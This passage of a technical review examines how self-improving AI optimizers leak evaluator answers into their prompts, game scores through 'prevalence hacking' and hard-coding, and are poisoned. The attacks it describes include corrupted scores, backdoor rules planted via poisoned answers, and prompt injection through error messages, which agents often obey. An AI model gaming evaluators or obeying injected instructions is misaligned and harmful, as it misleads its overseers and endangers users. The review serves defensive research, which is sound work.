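|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness, security only | 13.3 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 25% |
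| Meta-Harness, function and security | 16.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 20% |
| DGM | 20.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Harmony Harness | 36.6 | 26.6 | 20.0 | 55% |

DGM had the largest gain of the three older approaches on the search tasks but kept none of it on new tasks, even those with familiar crash types. Its harnesses must therefore have fitted the 30 search tasks themselves, not just their crash types. The percentages in the last column are imprecise because one task is worth 3.3 points. Meta-Harness kept the equivalent of one task and DGM none, while Harmony Harness kept six, a more convincing difference. On BaxBench, a benchmark of web applications, Harmony Harness kept 50% of its gain and DGM kept 34%.

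Detailed feedback doesn't always lead to hard-coding. Harmony Harness also lets the reflector read compiler errors, failing tests and crash traces from the search tasks, yet the best harness developed with this feedback produced working, secure code on 58.3% of the held-out tasks, compared with 43.3% for the original harness and 35.0% for one developed without the feedback. These results are from before the researchers added a component that plans each task separately. Yu and colleagues conclude that real execution results help a harness generalize, while learning patterns from the search tasks does not.

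The 35.0% harness's low score may reflect the method of rewriting as much as the missing feedback. The same scores appear elsewhere in the paper for a harness that the reflector rewrote as a single block, in a test that was supposed to vary only which parts it could change. The improvement over the original harness is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on the comparison with the 35.0% harness and was measured on tasks the reflector never saw.

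A test on a different benchmark is better still. A harness developed on SecRepoBench raised the share of working, secure web applications on BaxBench from 42.9% to 57.1%, while a Meta-Harness version lowered it to 39.3%. Assumptions about crashes in C programs couldn't have produced that gain. The researchers attribute it to an editing step that removes benchmark-specific facts or moves them to files that other benchmarks don't load. They tested this step directly on only six tasks, and including it solved one more task in each of two comparisons, so its contribution remains uncertain.

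### Never answering "unknown"

Some reflectors read answers without memorizing them. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave a reflector wrong target values. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 30 feedback items on each of three tasks: science questions, unusual arithmetic, and logic puzzles about who is lying. Training on wrong answers didn't significantly reduce accuracy on any task. Even after ten passes through the same 30 items, the model had not learned the wrong answers from the prompts, and training on correct answers showed no sign of overfitting either.

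The researchers suggest that prompts mostly gain general advice about format, length and persistence, and seldom anything from a single question. This conflicts with the copied values in GEPA's prompts. The instructions may explain the difference, since GEPA's standard instruction includes a request for specific facts about the task and the one in this experiment didn't. The experiments could also have missed small effects, especially in the versions with a separate validation step, which had only five runs each.

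General advice can still exploit the scored items. In the logic puzzles, the correct answer is occasionally "unknown" because the clues don't establish whether someone is lying. One of the best prompts contained the false claim that these puzzles always have definite answers, along with advice to treat the temptation to write "unknown" as a sign to dig deeper. This raised accuracy on the test set because the task model answered "unknown" too often, and that answer was usually wrong. Melcer and colleagues call this "prevalence hacking".

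In that run, the reflector got its feedback from another language model acting as a critic, so the true answers didn't cause this. On one puzzle, the critic wrote that all three people were telling the truth, although the clues didn't settle whether one of them was. The reflector then concluded that the puzzles were "designed to have definitive answers". When reflectors saw the true answers instead, they had to account for puzzles where "unknown" was correct, and usually wrote milder advice, such as trying several approaches first. The task model often followed this advice only partly and gave up early, so the more truthful prompts scored lower.

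The false prompt can score higher overall when few puzzles have the answer "unknown". Suppose that 90 of 100 puzzles have definite answers. A prompt that forbids "unknown" solves 80% of those and none of the other ten, for a total of 72. A more careful prompt solves 60% of the definite puzzles and nine of the ten unknown ones, for a total of 63. If half the puzzles were unknown, the same prompts would score 40 and 75. Someone choosing by overall score on a test set with the usual mixture would pick the first prompt and would not see that it fails every unknown puzzle.

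### Showing answers as supervised learning

The main defence of showing the reflector the answers is that doing so is ordinary supervised learning. A classifier also trains on correct labels, and this is accepted practice as long as its developers test it on other examples, where copied answers are useless.

This argument is good when the test items are new and nothing at test time has access to their answers. The held-out tasks did expose DGM's hard-coding. But a test set protects only the final measurement. A separate selection set could have rejected the hard-coded harnesses during the search, although none of the methods Yu and colleagues compared had one.

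The defence fails if the prompt writer can see the answers during the test. In the main AGOPS experiments, the prompt writer read the reference answers to the test questions as well. The task model passed 87.6% of the programming problems with its prompts, compared with 77.0% with the benchmark's own complete descriptions. The prompts could have described the problems better, but they could also have leaked algorithms from the answers. Testing on new questions wouldn't show which, because the writer would read those answers too. Richter and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound, since real users don't have the reference answer.

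Supervised learning also assumes that the test resembles the conditions in which people will use the artefact. If "unknown" will remain rare, a prompt that avoids it may be a reasonable choice. If not, developers need to score the rare answers separately or use a second, deliberately different test set, like the one with unfamiliar crash types. The hidden-rule benchmark depends on such a difference. If its test had contained only the airlines and other values that the feedback already revealed, ACE's lists would have looked like successful learning.

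## Experiments that hold the answers back

An evaluator with access to the answers can withhold them from its feedback. Researchers have tried deleting the answer from an otherwise detailed message, hiding whether the attempt succeeded, and reporting only what several failures have in common. These precautions prevent direct copying, but a reflector can often still infer the answer, and some of the precautions remove much of what makes feedback useful.

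### Deleting the answer from the message

The simplest precaution is to write the feedback with access to the answer and then delete the answer from it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *FEEDBACK FRICTION* to test how well models use good feedback. Their feedback model, GPT-4.1 mini, read the correct answer, a worked solution where one existed, and all of the task model's failed attempts. They instructed it to explain what had gone wrong without revealing the answer. A filter then replaced the complete correct answer with "[masked]" wherever it appeared in the message. The task model read the message and its own earlier attempts, then tried the question again, up to ten times. Questions it got right were not retried, so accuracy could not fall.

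The masked explanations helped much more than a verdict alone. After ten rounds, Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the 2024 AIME problems with explanations, but only about 47% when told only that its answer was wrong. On the GPQA science questions, the figures were 96.5% and 85.9%.

Still, the models usually stopped improving too early. Most of the gains came in the first two to four rounds. Jiang and colleagues compared the final scores with a target accuracy, which a model would reach if it acted on all the feedback it received. Even the best models ended 15 to 25 points short of this target on AIME and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA.

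To find out why, the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini sort the questions that two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet never solved by cause of failure. Depending on the dataset and the version, o4-mini attributed 62.8% to 100% of these failures to the task model not following clear and accurate feedback, and at most 30.8% to bad feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample. Neither the task model's confidence in its first answer nor its familiarity with the subject explained the resistance.

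These labels may be unfair to the task model, because masked feedback can be accurate but not very helpful. In one of the paper's examples of resistance, Llama 4 Scout chose wheat on a multiple-choice question about which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution. The feedback was to review the historical timeline and work out which cereal came first, but it included no fact that would identify the right one. The model chose wheat again, ignoring the hint that wheat was wrong, but a model that took the hint would still have had to guess among the other three crops.

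Masking hides very little on multiple-choice questions. GPQA has four options, so a model that never repeats a rejected answer will find the right one by the fourth attempt, whatever the message contains. Jiang and colleagues found that models tended to stick to one or two options instead. When the researchers sampled 25 answers per round and discarded those already rejected, accuracy rose on every kind of task they tried. On multiple-choice questions, much of that gain could come from elimination, which is a form of label reconstruction.

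The mask can even reveal the answer. If a message discusses all four options by letter and the filter hides only the correct one, the missing letter is the answer. Jiang and colleagues checked that their models didn't try to guess the masked text, so this probably didn't affect their results. A reflector that works for hundreds of turns to raise a score might be more likely to guess.

### Steps that imply the answer

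A filter that removes only the final answer leaves the intermediate steps in the feedback. For the trapezoid problem, the filtered feedback might be "The parallel sides average 575. Now subtract 333 to get [masked]." The filter has removed 242, but the task model can recover it with one subtraction.

Jiang and colleagues dealt with this problem in their multiplication task. Their worked solutions split each product into four easier ones. For example, 19,365 × 12,534 becomes (19,000 + 365) × (12,000 + 534), which produces the partial products 228,000,000, 10,146,000, 4,380,000 and 194,910. Adding these gives the answer, 242,720,910. (The paper prints a slightly different total, apparently by mistake.) The researchers masked the four partial products as well as the answer, so that the task would not reduce to addition.

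In a harder version with numbers in base 16, the intermediate products stayed visible and only the final sum was masked. No model exceeded 20% accuracy after ten rounds. So a particular model may be unable to use a leak that looks obvious. That inability would be a poor basis for a security policy, though, since a model with a calculator could compute the sum at once.

Masking has no natural stopping point. The final answer follows from the last step, which follows from the step before it, so a filter that removed everything that implies the answer would also remove the explanation. On a mathematics problem, the most useful feedback may be the one step the task model was missing, and a capable model needs nothing else to finish.

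### What the suggested fix is worth

*In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used a similar precaution in a different kind of loop. Its feedback model, GPT-5-mini, had the correct answer and wrote a comment that identified the earliest serious error and suggested a fix. Software then masked any passage in the comment that revealed the answer.

In the ordinary version, the task model read the comment and rewrote its whole response. In the in-place version, GPT-5-mini replaced the faulty sentence in the response, deleted later text that depended on it, and let the task model continue from there. The edit could leak the answer too, so the software also cut any part of it that exposed the solution.

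Choi and colleagues then tested weaker feedback that identified the error but didn't suggest a fix. The table gives accuracy at the last of ten turns on a version of GPQA without answer options and on MATH-hard, a set of hard mathematics problems.

| Task and model | First answer | Rewriting, with suggested fix | Rewriting, error only | In-place, with suggested fix | In-place, error only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
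| GPQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 10.3% | 46.0% | 15.9% | 69.1% | 23.0% |
| GPQA, Gemma 3 4B | 5.6% | 27.0% | 11.1% | 53.2% | 15.1% |
| MATH-hard, Gemma 3 4B | 49.2% | 82.8% | 67.0% | 87.6% | 72.2% |

Without the suggested fix, most of the improvement on GPQA disappeared. This qualifies the finding by Tyen and colleagues that a model can correct an error once it knows where the error is. That may hold when the model has the necessary knowledge and made a slip, but a small model that doesn't know the relevant chemistry gains little from learning which sentence is wrong.

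The same results may also partly reflect leakage. The suggested fixes added 46 points to Qwen's GPQA score with in-place editing, even though all the comments had passed through the mask. Some of that gain must come from scientific knowledge that Qwen lacked. But the answer to a science question is often a single fact or formula, so correcting the reasoning can come very close to stating the answer. The experiment can't separate the two effects, because the feedback model could see the answer when it wrote each fix.

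On the logic puzzles in the same study, the feedback revealed correct answers. Each puzzle is a grid with up to 36 cells, and a program gave the task model the correct values of up to four wrong cells per turn, as in "the name of House 1 is Eric, not Alice". Over ten turns, this is enough to fill in the largest grid. These results help measure whether models accept corrections, but they shouldn't count as evidence that masked feedback works.

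Both studies also tested the revised answer on the same question the feedback was about, so they show that masked explanations help a model repair an answer, but not that the model could write a better prompt or harness for other questions. The experiments on hidden verdicts come closer to testing that.

### Learning without a verdict

An evaluator can withhold both the answer and whether the attempt succeeded, which leaves the reflector only the trace to learn from. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three existing methods, which store lessons in a memory, a skill document or a harness. The agents did household tasks in a text-based simulation, handled customer-service requests, used websites and shopped online.

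For each model, the researchers chose tasks it had failed three times in a row. The agent started with no stored lessons, attempted the tasks one by one, and reflected only on new failures. It could see what its actions did and any error messages, but no verdict, score or expected answer. After each update, the agent retried the tasks it had just reflected on. At intervals, it also attempted a fixed set of new tasks.

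The agents fixed some of their earlier failures but seldom got better at new tasks. On the four websites, the success rate on retried tasks ranged from 3.5% to 15.4%. One small model went from solving seven of 27 new tasks on a Reddit-like forum to two. An 800-task run in the household simulation produced no lasting improvement either. There were exceptions, such as a larger model whose average shopping score on new tasks rose from 21.6 to 32.2 out of 100.

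An agent that doesn't know it has failed can learn the wrong lesson. In one household task, the agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It searched ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there, and ran out of steps while looking for the lamp. Afterwards, it wrote a memory entry that praised its systematic search and recommended the same approach. Annotators who reviewed lessons from the memory method in this simulation found that 41.3% treated something that had contributed to a failure as a success.

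Even a single bit of feedback would have contradicted that memory entry. Zhao and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the agent saw the official verdict, the score and the detailed checks. For customer-service tasks, these checks can include the expected actions. One example in the paper reveals much of the answer by listing the order number, the new address and the payment method that the agent should have used.

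This feedback produced limited gains on new tasks, and agents that learned from their own successes improved considerably more. The comparison used one model, and the agents that learned from successes also practised on easier tasks, so their advantage may not come entirely from seeing successes.

The researchers tested five combinations of model, method and environment in which the agent kept only lessons that people had verified as correct. Retries improved in all five, but in four of them the agent did no better on new tasks than it did with no lessons. Many of the correct lessons were too specific to the original task. Hiding the verdict therefore does harm, but it wasn't the main reason these agents failed to generalize.

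The software still used the verdict to choose which attempts the agent reflected on, so every reflection was about a failure. The agents didn't know this, but an agent that did could infer the verdict from being asked to reflect. The skill-document method also used validation scores to choose which revisions to keep, although the agent never saw the scores.

How much hiding the labels hurts performance depends on what else the reflector can observe. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the ACE playbook, tested it with and without correct labels. On tasks where an agent operates simulated apps by writing code, ACE did nearly as well without labels, because failed commands revealed many of the mistakes. It depended on labels much more when classifying items in financial documents, where a wrong answer produces no error message.

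### Reflection during training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LANPO*, hid the verdict for a different reason. They were training a model's weights on mathematics problems with GRPO, and wanted it to learn from its earlier attempts as well as from scores. At first, they showed the model the correct answer to the problem it was working on. Accuracy on the training problems jumped, but accuracy on test problems was no better than with ordinary GRPO, because the model had learned to use an answer that wasn't available during the test.

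The alternative is to show the model one of its own earlier solutions without revealing whether it is correct. The model criticizes the solution step by step and writes a new one. The evaluator then scores the new solution, and the software uses the score to adjust the model's weights. The correct answer still influences training, but only through a score computed after the model has finished writing.

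This produced modest gains. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 44.3% accuracy across four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 42.8% for GRPO. When both models could review and revise their answers, they averaged 45.8% and 44.1%, respectively. A 14-billion-parameter model gained 1.8 points without revision.

Even the gain for the smaller model may be partly luck. Li and colleagues tried three settings for how often the model saw an earlier attempt, and the 44.3% comes from the best of them. At the middle setting, the average was 43.6%, only 0.8 points above GRPO. They compared the settings on the same benchmarks they used for the final results, so those benchmarks partly served to select the best setting.

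LANPO can also show the model lessons from similar problems that it solved during training. On the smaller model, looking up these lessons during the test raised average accuracy from 44.7% to 47.4%. Almost all of the gain came from one American mathematics contest, the AMC, where accuracy rose by 11.7 points. The lessons may have contained methods that suited the AMC well. The lookup also finds close matches, so if some training problems were nearly identical to AMC problems, a summary of the solution could have helped the model reach the same answer.

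### A report before the verdict

A system can also hide the verdict temporarily. In Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' *HARNESS COMPASS* (2026), a system for improving a coding agent's harness, the agent writes two reports about each failed task. In the first, written before it sees the result, it describes where the harness got in its way and which other tools would have helped. The software then reveals the verdict and the evaluator's output, and in the second report the agent decides whether the harness, its own reasoning, an ambiguous task or the environment caused the failure.

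This order is meant to keep hindsight from distorting the first report. An agent that knows it failed may blame a missing tool for its own reasoning mistake. The software merges the two reports, and another model discards complaints that the trace doesn't support. The reflector reads what remains alongside its usual evidence.

Only the second report can leak the evaluator's findings, because the agent hasn't seen them when it writes the first. To keep leaked findings out of the harness, Zhang and colleagues instruct the reflector never to write anything specific to one task, such as the name of a test or a private function. This rule, which they call the generalization gate, covers every part of the harness, but it is mainly an instruction in the reflector's prompt, so it works only as well as the reflector follows it.

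They developed the harness on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, and kept 450 others for testing. The table shows the results as they added each part of the system.

| Version of the system | Solved, 50 search tasks | Solved, 450 new tasks | Turns used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 54.0% | 51.6% | 0 |
| With the generalization gate | 62.0% | 58.4% | 2 |
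| With the gate and the agent's reports | 66.0% | 55.8% | 12 |
| With the gate, the reports and a merging step | 66.0% | 60.4% | 5 |

The reports raised the score on the search tasks but lowered it on new ones by 2.6 points, or about 12 tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that edits based on the reports overfitted to the search tasks. That is plausible, since the second report draws on the evaluator's output. But the version with the reports also ran for ten more turns, and every turn is another chance to select a harness that happens to suit the same 50 tasks. Both reports were added together, so the table doesn't show their separate effects.

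In the merging step, the system develops changes to the code and changes to the written instructions separately, then combines the better version with useful parts of the other. The model that combines them must discard anything specific to one task and anything it can't tell was helpful. Performance on new tasks then rose to its highest level in the experiment. Filtering what goes into the harness seems to have mattered at least as much as filtering what the reflector reads.

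### Grouping failures by cause

An evaluator can also describe a pattern instead of individual items. In Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' *Self-Harness* (2026), a model improves its own harness, and the software groups the model's failures before the model sees them. The software labels each failure with what the evaluator rejected, whether the agent's behaviour caused it, and what kind of behaviour it was. Only failures with identical labels go into the same group. Two tasks that ran out of time would go into different groups if one agent kept repeating a failed command and the other spent too long exploring.

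The model receives the largest and most fixable groups first, along with a record of what already works and which edits it has tried. It then proposes several small changes, each aimed at one group. For mathematics, a group might be described as "the solution skipped a necessary averaging step", which would cover the trapezoid problem without mentioning 242.

Most of the changes that survived were general. One was an instruction to create a first version of the required output file as early as possible. Another made the agent stop and reconsider after 50 messages from its tools. Neither contains an answer to a task, and both would make sense on tasks the model had never seen.

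This is encouraging, but grouping failures doesn't guarantee that the answers are held back. The description of each group still includes representative tasks and evidence from the evaluator. If that evidence contains a message like "expected 242, got 317", the model receives the answer along with the pattern. If a group contains only one failure, its description just describes that item under a more general heading.

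Zhang and colleagues report that one model's success rate on TerminalBench-2 rose from 40.5% to 61.9% on tasks whose traces it had never seen. They call these tasks "held-out", but the software used their scores to decide which changes to keep, which makes them a selection set. The software rejected any change that lowered the score on either set of tasks, so improvement on both partly resulted from this selection.

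With only 21 held-out tasks, each attempted twice, that gain amounts to nine more successful attempts. Luck could explain part of it, but can't easily explain the largest gain, from 41.1% to 77.8% on 90 held-out tasks with simulated apps. The experiments compare the starting harness with the final one, so they measure the benefit of the whole loop rather than of grouping failures alone.

### Skill or the grader's demands

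A reflector can learn what an evaluator requires without seeing an answer. In the *FINCosmos* benchmark (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), for example, a language model plays an investor with a particular trading strategy. The agent has to ask about the strategy, find market data on the web, test the strategy on past prices and deliver the results. The evaluator compares the work with the hidden strategy and advises the agent on what to fix, without revealing the strategy.

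The tasks are difficult, and the evaluator accepted none of the 150 sessions that the researchers ran with four agents and one model without tools. In 25 of the agents' 120 sessions, the agent delivered the strategy that the investor wanted, but it never delivered a list of trades that reproduced the returns it reported. Yet an agent with a persistent memory, which failed all ten tasks at first, eventually learned them all with the help of the feedback.

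It could have done so partly by remembering the strategies. The investor answers direct questions and points out which part of a delivery is wrong. If the agent saved these replies in its memory, it would start later sessions on the same task already knowing what the investor wanted, even if the evaluator's feedback leaked nothing.

The agent could also have learned the evaluator's requirements. Fifteen of the checks are vetoes, so failing any one of them leads to rejection. After several rejections, an agent can work out which files and figures it must deliver. Some of this is a useful skill, because an investor should want results that can be reproduced from the trades. It is less valuable if the agent has learned only the format this evaluator expects.

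Success on the original ten tasks can't separate these explanations, but new tasks would help. The benchmark's generator can produce about 3.8 million strategies, not counting variations in values such as the size of a stop-loss. If the agent kept its memory and succeeded with a new strategy on the first attempt, it could not have remembered that strategy from an earlier session. To find out whether the agent had learned to do the work or only to satisfy the evaluator, someone would also have to judge the results another way, such as by having financial experts review them.

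### Hiding the answers from the task model

Evo-Bench (2026) lets the reflector, the model that improves the harness, read the expected answers but hides them from the model that runs the tasks.

Separate views block the most direct kind of cheating, in which a task model with command-line access searches the task files for the answer file and copies from it. They also keep the model from coming across the answers there by accident, for example in a log left over from an earlier evaluation.

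But the reflector passes the harness to the task model. If it writes an answer into a prompt, a memory file or a line of code, the task model will receive that answer as part of its instructions. The prompt writer in Richter and colleagues' experiments could leak answers in the same way. A harness could also leak an answer without stating it word for word, through a rule that applies to only one task or an example whose solution happens to match a scored item.

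A harness can also hold far more answers than a short message can. Checking the task model's files for the answer key would not reveal these leaked answers, because they would be in the instructions that the task model is supposed to read. Developers would have to inspect the harness or test it on tasks whose answers the reflector has never seen.

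## Experiments in which an outsider tampers with the feedback

Withholding the answers protects the feedback's secrecy. Feedback also needs integrity, meaning that outsiders can't alter it or add their own text. A reflector turns what it reads into standing instructions, so a corrupted message can keep doing harm after someone deletes it.

### Corrupted scores and false feedback

*Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an outsider could make a prompt optimizer weaken a model's safety. The attacker can submit queries that the developer uses for optimization, and in some conditions also controls the score, but can't change the model's weights or the optimizer's code. This could happen to a company that optimizes its prompt on customer conversations it isn't allowed to read, or that gets its scores from an outside service.

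The experiments used HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that a model should refuse. The researchers ran TextGrad, which revises a prompt by following written criticism, for 50 steps on 100 of these requests, ten at a time. They used 300 others to measure the attack success rate, the share of requests that the model fulfils. GPT-4.1 was both the task model and the reflector. A developer might stop optimizing at any step, so the researchers' measure is the highest rate during optimization minus the initial rate.

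| What the reflector received | Initial rate | Highest rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries, honest helpfulness score | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Harmful queries, honest score from another reward model | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Harmful queries, honest correctness score | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Harmful queries, score replaced by a measure of harm | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| False feedback inside the queries, honest helpfulness score | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
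| The same, with the boundaries of each query marked | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

(Rounding explains the small mismatches in the last column.)

Harmful queries alone made the model slightly safer. After the first batch, the reflector rewrote the prompt to prioritize safety, although its instructions mentioned only helpfulness.

The corrupted score had the opposite effect. The reflector was still instructed to improve helpfulness, but harmful responses received higher scores, and it wrote prompts that encouraged them. A second optimizer, Trace, produced a similar increase of 0.45. A false score can therefore affect the prompts directly as well as mislead the selection rule, because a reflector that reads the scores beside the responses can infer what they reward and write that into the prompt.

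An attacker can place false feedback in user data without access to the evaluator. The reflector receives queries and scores together, and it can treat text in a query as the evaluator's verdict. The attack was much stronger with the correctness score, where its success rate rose by 0.48.

The choice of metric also mattered when no one tampered with the feedback. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the helpfulness score partly rewards harmlessness, while the two alternatives measure something closer to pure helpfulness or correctness. So a developer could make a prompt less safe by choosing a reasonable-sounding metric, at least if many of the queries are harmful.

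As a defence, the researchers marked where each query begins and ends, so that the reflector could tell user text from real feedback. This cut the increase from 0.23 to 0.07 without lowering the average helpfulness score. It takes little effort and seems worth doing, but the highest attack success rate was still about twice the initial one. The researchers didn't test an attacker who imitates the marks, so a developer should at least remove imitations from user text.

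All these results come from one model, and taking the maximum over 50 steps exaggerates small increases. With 300 requests and a true rate of 7%, chance alone could push the highest of 50 independent measurements about three points above the true rate. That might explain part of the 0.07 but very little of the 0.48. This upward bias also makes the −0.02 more convincing, since the rate never exceeded its starting value.

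In a more realistic mixture, where only 10% of the queries came from HarmBench, the rate rose by 0.10 with false feedback. No run used the same mixture without false feedback, so we don't know how much of the increase the attack caused.

An attacker may also be able to influence an honest evaluator. Ming, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge*, identified unreliable judges as a weakness of systems in which one model criticizes another. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) measures how easily such judges can be swayed. A hedged remark pointing to the opposite verdict reversed an average of 11% of the verdicts that four judge models had initially got right. The remark was in the judge's system prompt, which outsiders can seldom edit, so the figure may not apply to text inside the attempt being judged.

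### A rule that ordinary tests miss

Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor*, corrupted the reference answers instead. They attacked SkillOpt, an optimizer that maintains a document of standing instructions (a *skill*) for the task model. The attacker contributes questions with a particular tag and gives the same irrelevant phrase as the correct answer to each. The attack is possible wherever developers collect questions and answers from the public or from a shared dataset.

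In the main experiment, 30% of the 400 questions in the feedback set were poisoned, and the selection set was clean. In all three runs, the reflector wrote a rule to answer tagged questions with the phrase. With the final skills, the task model answered with the phrase on all 200 tagged test questions and none of the 200 ordinary ones. Deleting the rule from one skill stopped the behaviour completely.

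A clean selection set didn't reveal this because the rule has no effect on ordinary questions. The rule doesn't improve the score, but SkillOpt accepts or rejects several edits together, so it can accept a harmful edit along with a useful one. On a set of 40 questions, adding the rule alone left the average score at 0.17, while a useful edit raised it to 0.37 without the rule and 0.38 with it. A clean test set doesn't reveal the problem either. In the one run with a matching comparison, the model answered 169 of 200 ordinary questions correctly with the poisoned skill and 171 with a skill from clean data.

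Poisoning the selection set makes the attack easier. With ten poisoned items among 100 in the feedback set, the reflector wrote the rule, but no version containing it won on clean selection items. When 5, 10 or 20 of the 100 selection items were also poisoned, a version containing the rule won each time, although Koh and colleagues ran each condition only once. In the run with ten, a skill with the rule scored 77 and its predecessor scored 70. The skill with the rule gave the poisoned answer on all ten poisoned items and answered 67 of the 90 clean items correctly. If the predecessor missed all ten poisoned items, it answered 70 of the clean items correctly, so the skill with the rule was worse on clean items and won because of the poisoned ones.

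The attack failed on spreadsheet tasks, where the task model had to make an extra change to a workbook while completing its assigned work. The reflector detected the pattern but left out the exact values because its instructions forbade hard-coding. When the researchers relaxed that instruction, the exact rule appeared in all three runs, but in two of them a limit on the number of edits kept it out of the skill. In the third, the rule made it into the skill, and the task model followed it on 32 of 40 tagged workbooks.

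An instruction against hard-coding can therefore block some poisoning, but not reliably. The reflector in the question-answering experiment had nearly the same instruction and copied the phrase anyway. Koh and colleagues also tested only one optimizer with one model, and the two tasks used different settings, so the difficulty of the spreadsheet task may not be what protected it from the poisoning.

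### Records from other users

Some systems learn from records of many users' sessions, so any user can influence the shared instructions. In *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added three records from an attacker to batches of 30. The attacker's instruction entered the skill in 546 of 600 trials with SkillClaw, which combines sessions from different users, and in 369 of 600 with Trace2Skill, which analyses successes and failures separately. The researchers used harmless stand-ins for the dangerous actions and checked only the text of the skill, so these figures don't show how often a task model would follow the instruction.

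The attacker's instruction entered the skill in 5 of 25 trials when one of 30 records came from the attacker, in 21 when two did, and in all 25 when three did. These systems look for recurring patterns, which filters out accidental errors but doesn't stop an attacker who can submit the same lesson twice.

Chen and colleagues also tried a check on where the evidence came from, which required support from at least three users in three distinct groups, with no group supplying most of it. The check blocked all 25 attacks from a single group and accepted the one legitimate example they tried. An attacker with several convincing accounts might still pass, and one example gives little indication of how much honest feedback the check would reject.

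Zhao and colleagues found that malicious queries did no harm, but this shouldn't reassure operators of such systems. *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack in which queries influence the agent's own records, which the reflector then turns into a skill. The attacker never touches the score or the skill file. However, a query-based attack that Koh and colleagues tried on their spreadsheet tasks never produced the intended behaviour in 120 attempts.

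Even true feedback can do damage. In *OEP* (2026), the attacker supplies experiences that are correct in their original setting, and the agent generalizes them into harmful rules. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a security system that learns from genuine attacks and can write itself a policy that blocks them but causes a lasting loss of service. Fact-checking each record would miss both problems, because the error is in the lesson the reflector draws.

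### Error messages that contain other people's text

Even an uncompromised evaluator can pass on an outsider's text verbatim. Error messages often quote the input that caused the failure, the contents of a web page, or the output of the program under test. In "expected 242, got 317", for example, the second number comes from the attempt. If the attempt contains a paragraph of instructions instead of a number, an evaluator that quotes it without checking will include those instructions in the feedback.

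Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, tested how coding agents respond to such text. An agent had to repair a program that used a service controlled by someone else. The researchers put the same unsafe instruction in a document, a log, or the service's reply to a failed request, and made sure the agent read it in every case.

| Where the instruction appeared | GPT-5.4-mini followed it | Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed it |
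|---|---|---|
| Project document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Log file | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| Diagnostic reply to the agent's own request | 93.3% | 97.8% |

A diagnostic reply is probably so persuasive because the agent has just asked what went wrong and needs the reply to continue. The reply is also the closest of the three to what an evaluator sends a reflector. The product agents Codex and Claude Code resisted more often, but a wider set of attacks still succeeded in about 60% of trials.

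These experiments mostly measured immediate actions, not lasting changes to a prompt or skill. In one test, however, the agent also copied the instruction into a new file, where a fresh agent found and followed it. This continued through five agents in a row with each of three models. A reflector that only writes prompts can't run a dangerous command itself, but it could pass the instruction to a task model that can.

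A general warning that diagnostics might be unsafe had little effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still followed 94.7% of the malicious instructions, and GPT-5.4-mini followed 66.0%. A detailed policy against specific actions reduced these figures to 6.0% and 11.3%, but it also blocked many comparable legitimate requests, of which the agents completed only 60.7% and 20.7%.

Agents don't always follow the advice in an error message. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) included a test in which an error message advised the agent to install an unrelated package, and every agent refused in every run. The agents noticed that the project didn't list the package and already contained the code they needed. By contrast, Fu and colleagues' agents nearly always installed an untrusted package, perhaps because the advice came from a live service whose workings they couldn't inspect. Agents may need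 something to check a message against in order to reject it.

Trust in the source matters outside programming too. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that agents doing legal work treated notes planted in case files like genuine instructions from a partner. Attacks through the environment succeeded 3.6 times as often in legal work as in finance, where the planted text was in web pages. Agents may be especially vulnerable to text that reaches them through the evaluator, since they have good reason to trust the evaluator.

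The safest way to handle error strings is for the evaluator to write the message itself and quote as little as possible. On an AIME problem, it can check that the submitted answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 before repeating it, so the repeated text can't contain an instruction. It can often reduce a compiler error to an error code and a line number. This isn't always practical, because the reflector may need the program's output as evidence. In that case, boundary marks are a sensible minimum, though Zhao and colleagues tested them on user queries rather than error messages.

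### Private examples in optimized prompts

An outsider who can't alter the feedback may still learn from the artefact it produces. A copied feedback item does little harm to a benchmark score, but is a serious leak if it is a patient's record. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *DP-OPT*, found that an optimizer called DLN-1 had copied three training examples into a prompt for classifying the sentiment of film reviews, changing only the capitalization. Anyone who obtained the prompt could read them. *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs* (2025) finds that private information can also leak from *soft prompts*, which consist of numbers instead of words.

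Hong and colleagues proposed writing the prompt on the owner's computer with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single item. A local model processes many separate groups of examples, and a noisy vote among the groups determines the wording, so a phrase that appears in only one person's record is unlikely to end up in the prompt.

In *DP-ES* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the reflector rewrites prompts without seeing any records or feedback on them, and the software adds random noise to the scores before choosing which prompts to keep. The method guarantees that changing one record can at most roughly double the probability of any final prompt, apart from a tiny allowance for failure. In a test with 200 invented customer profiles, the final prompt contained none of 1,200 private strings. A comparison prompt contained 40, but its reflector had seen the records and been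 told to include them, so this comparison is much weaker evidence than the formal guarantee.

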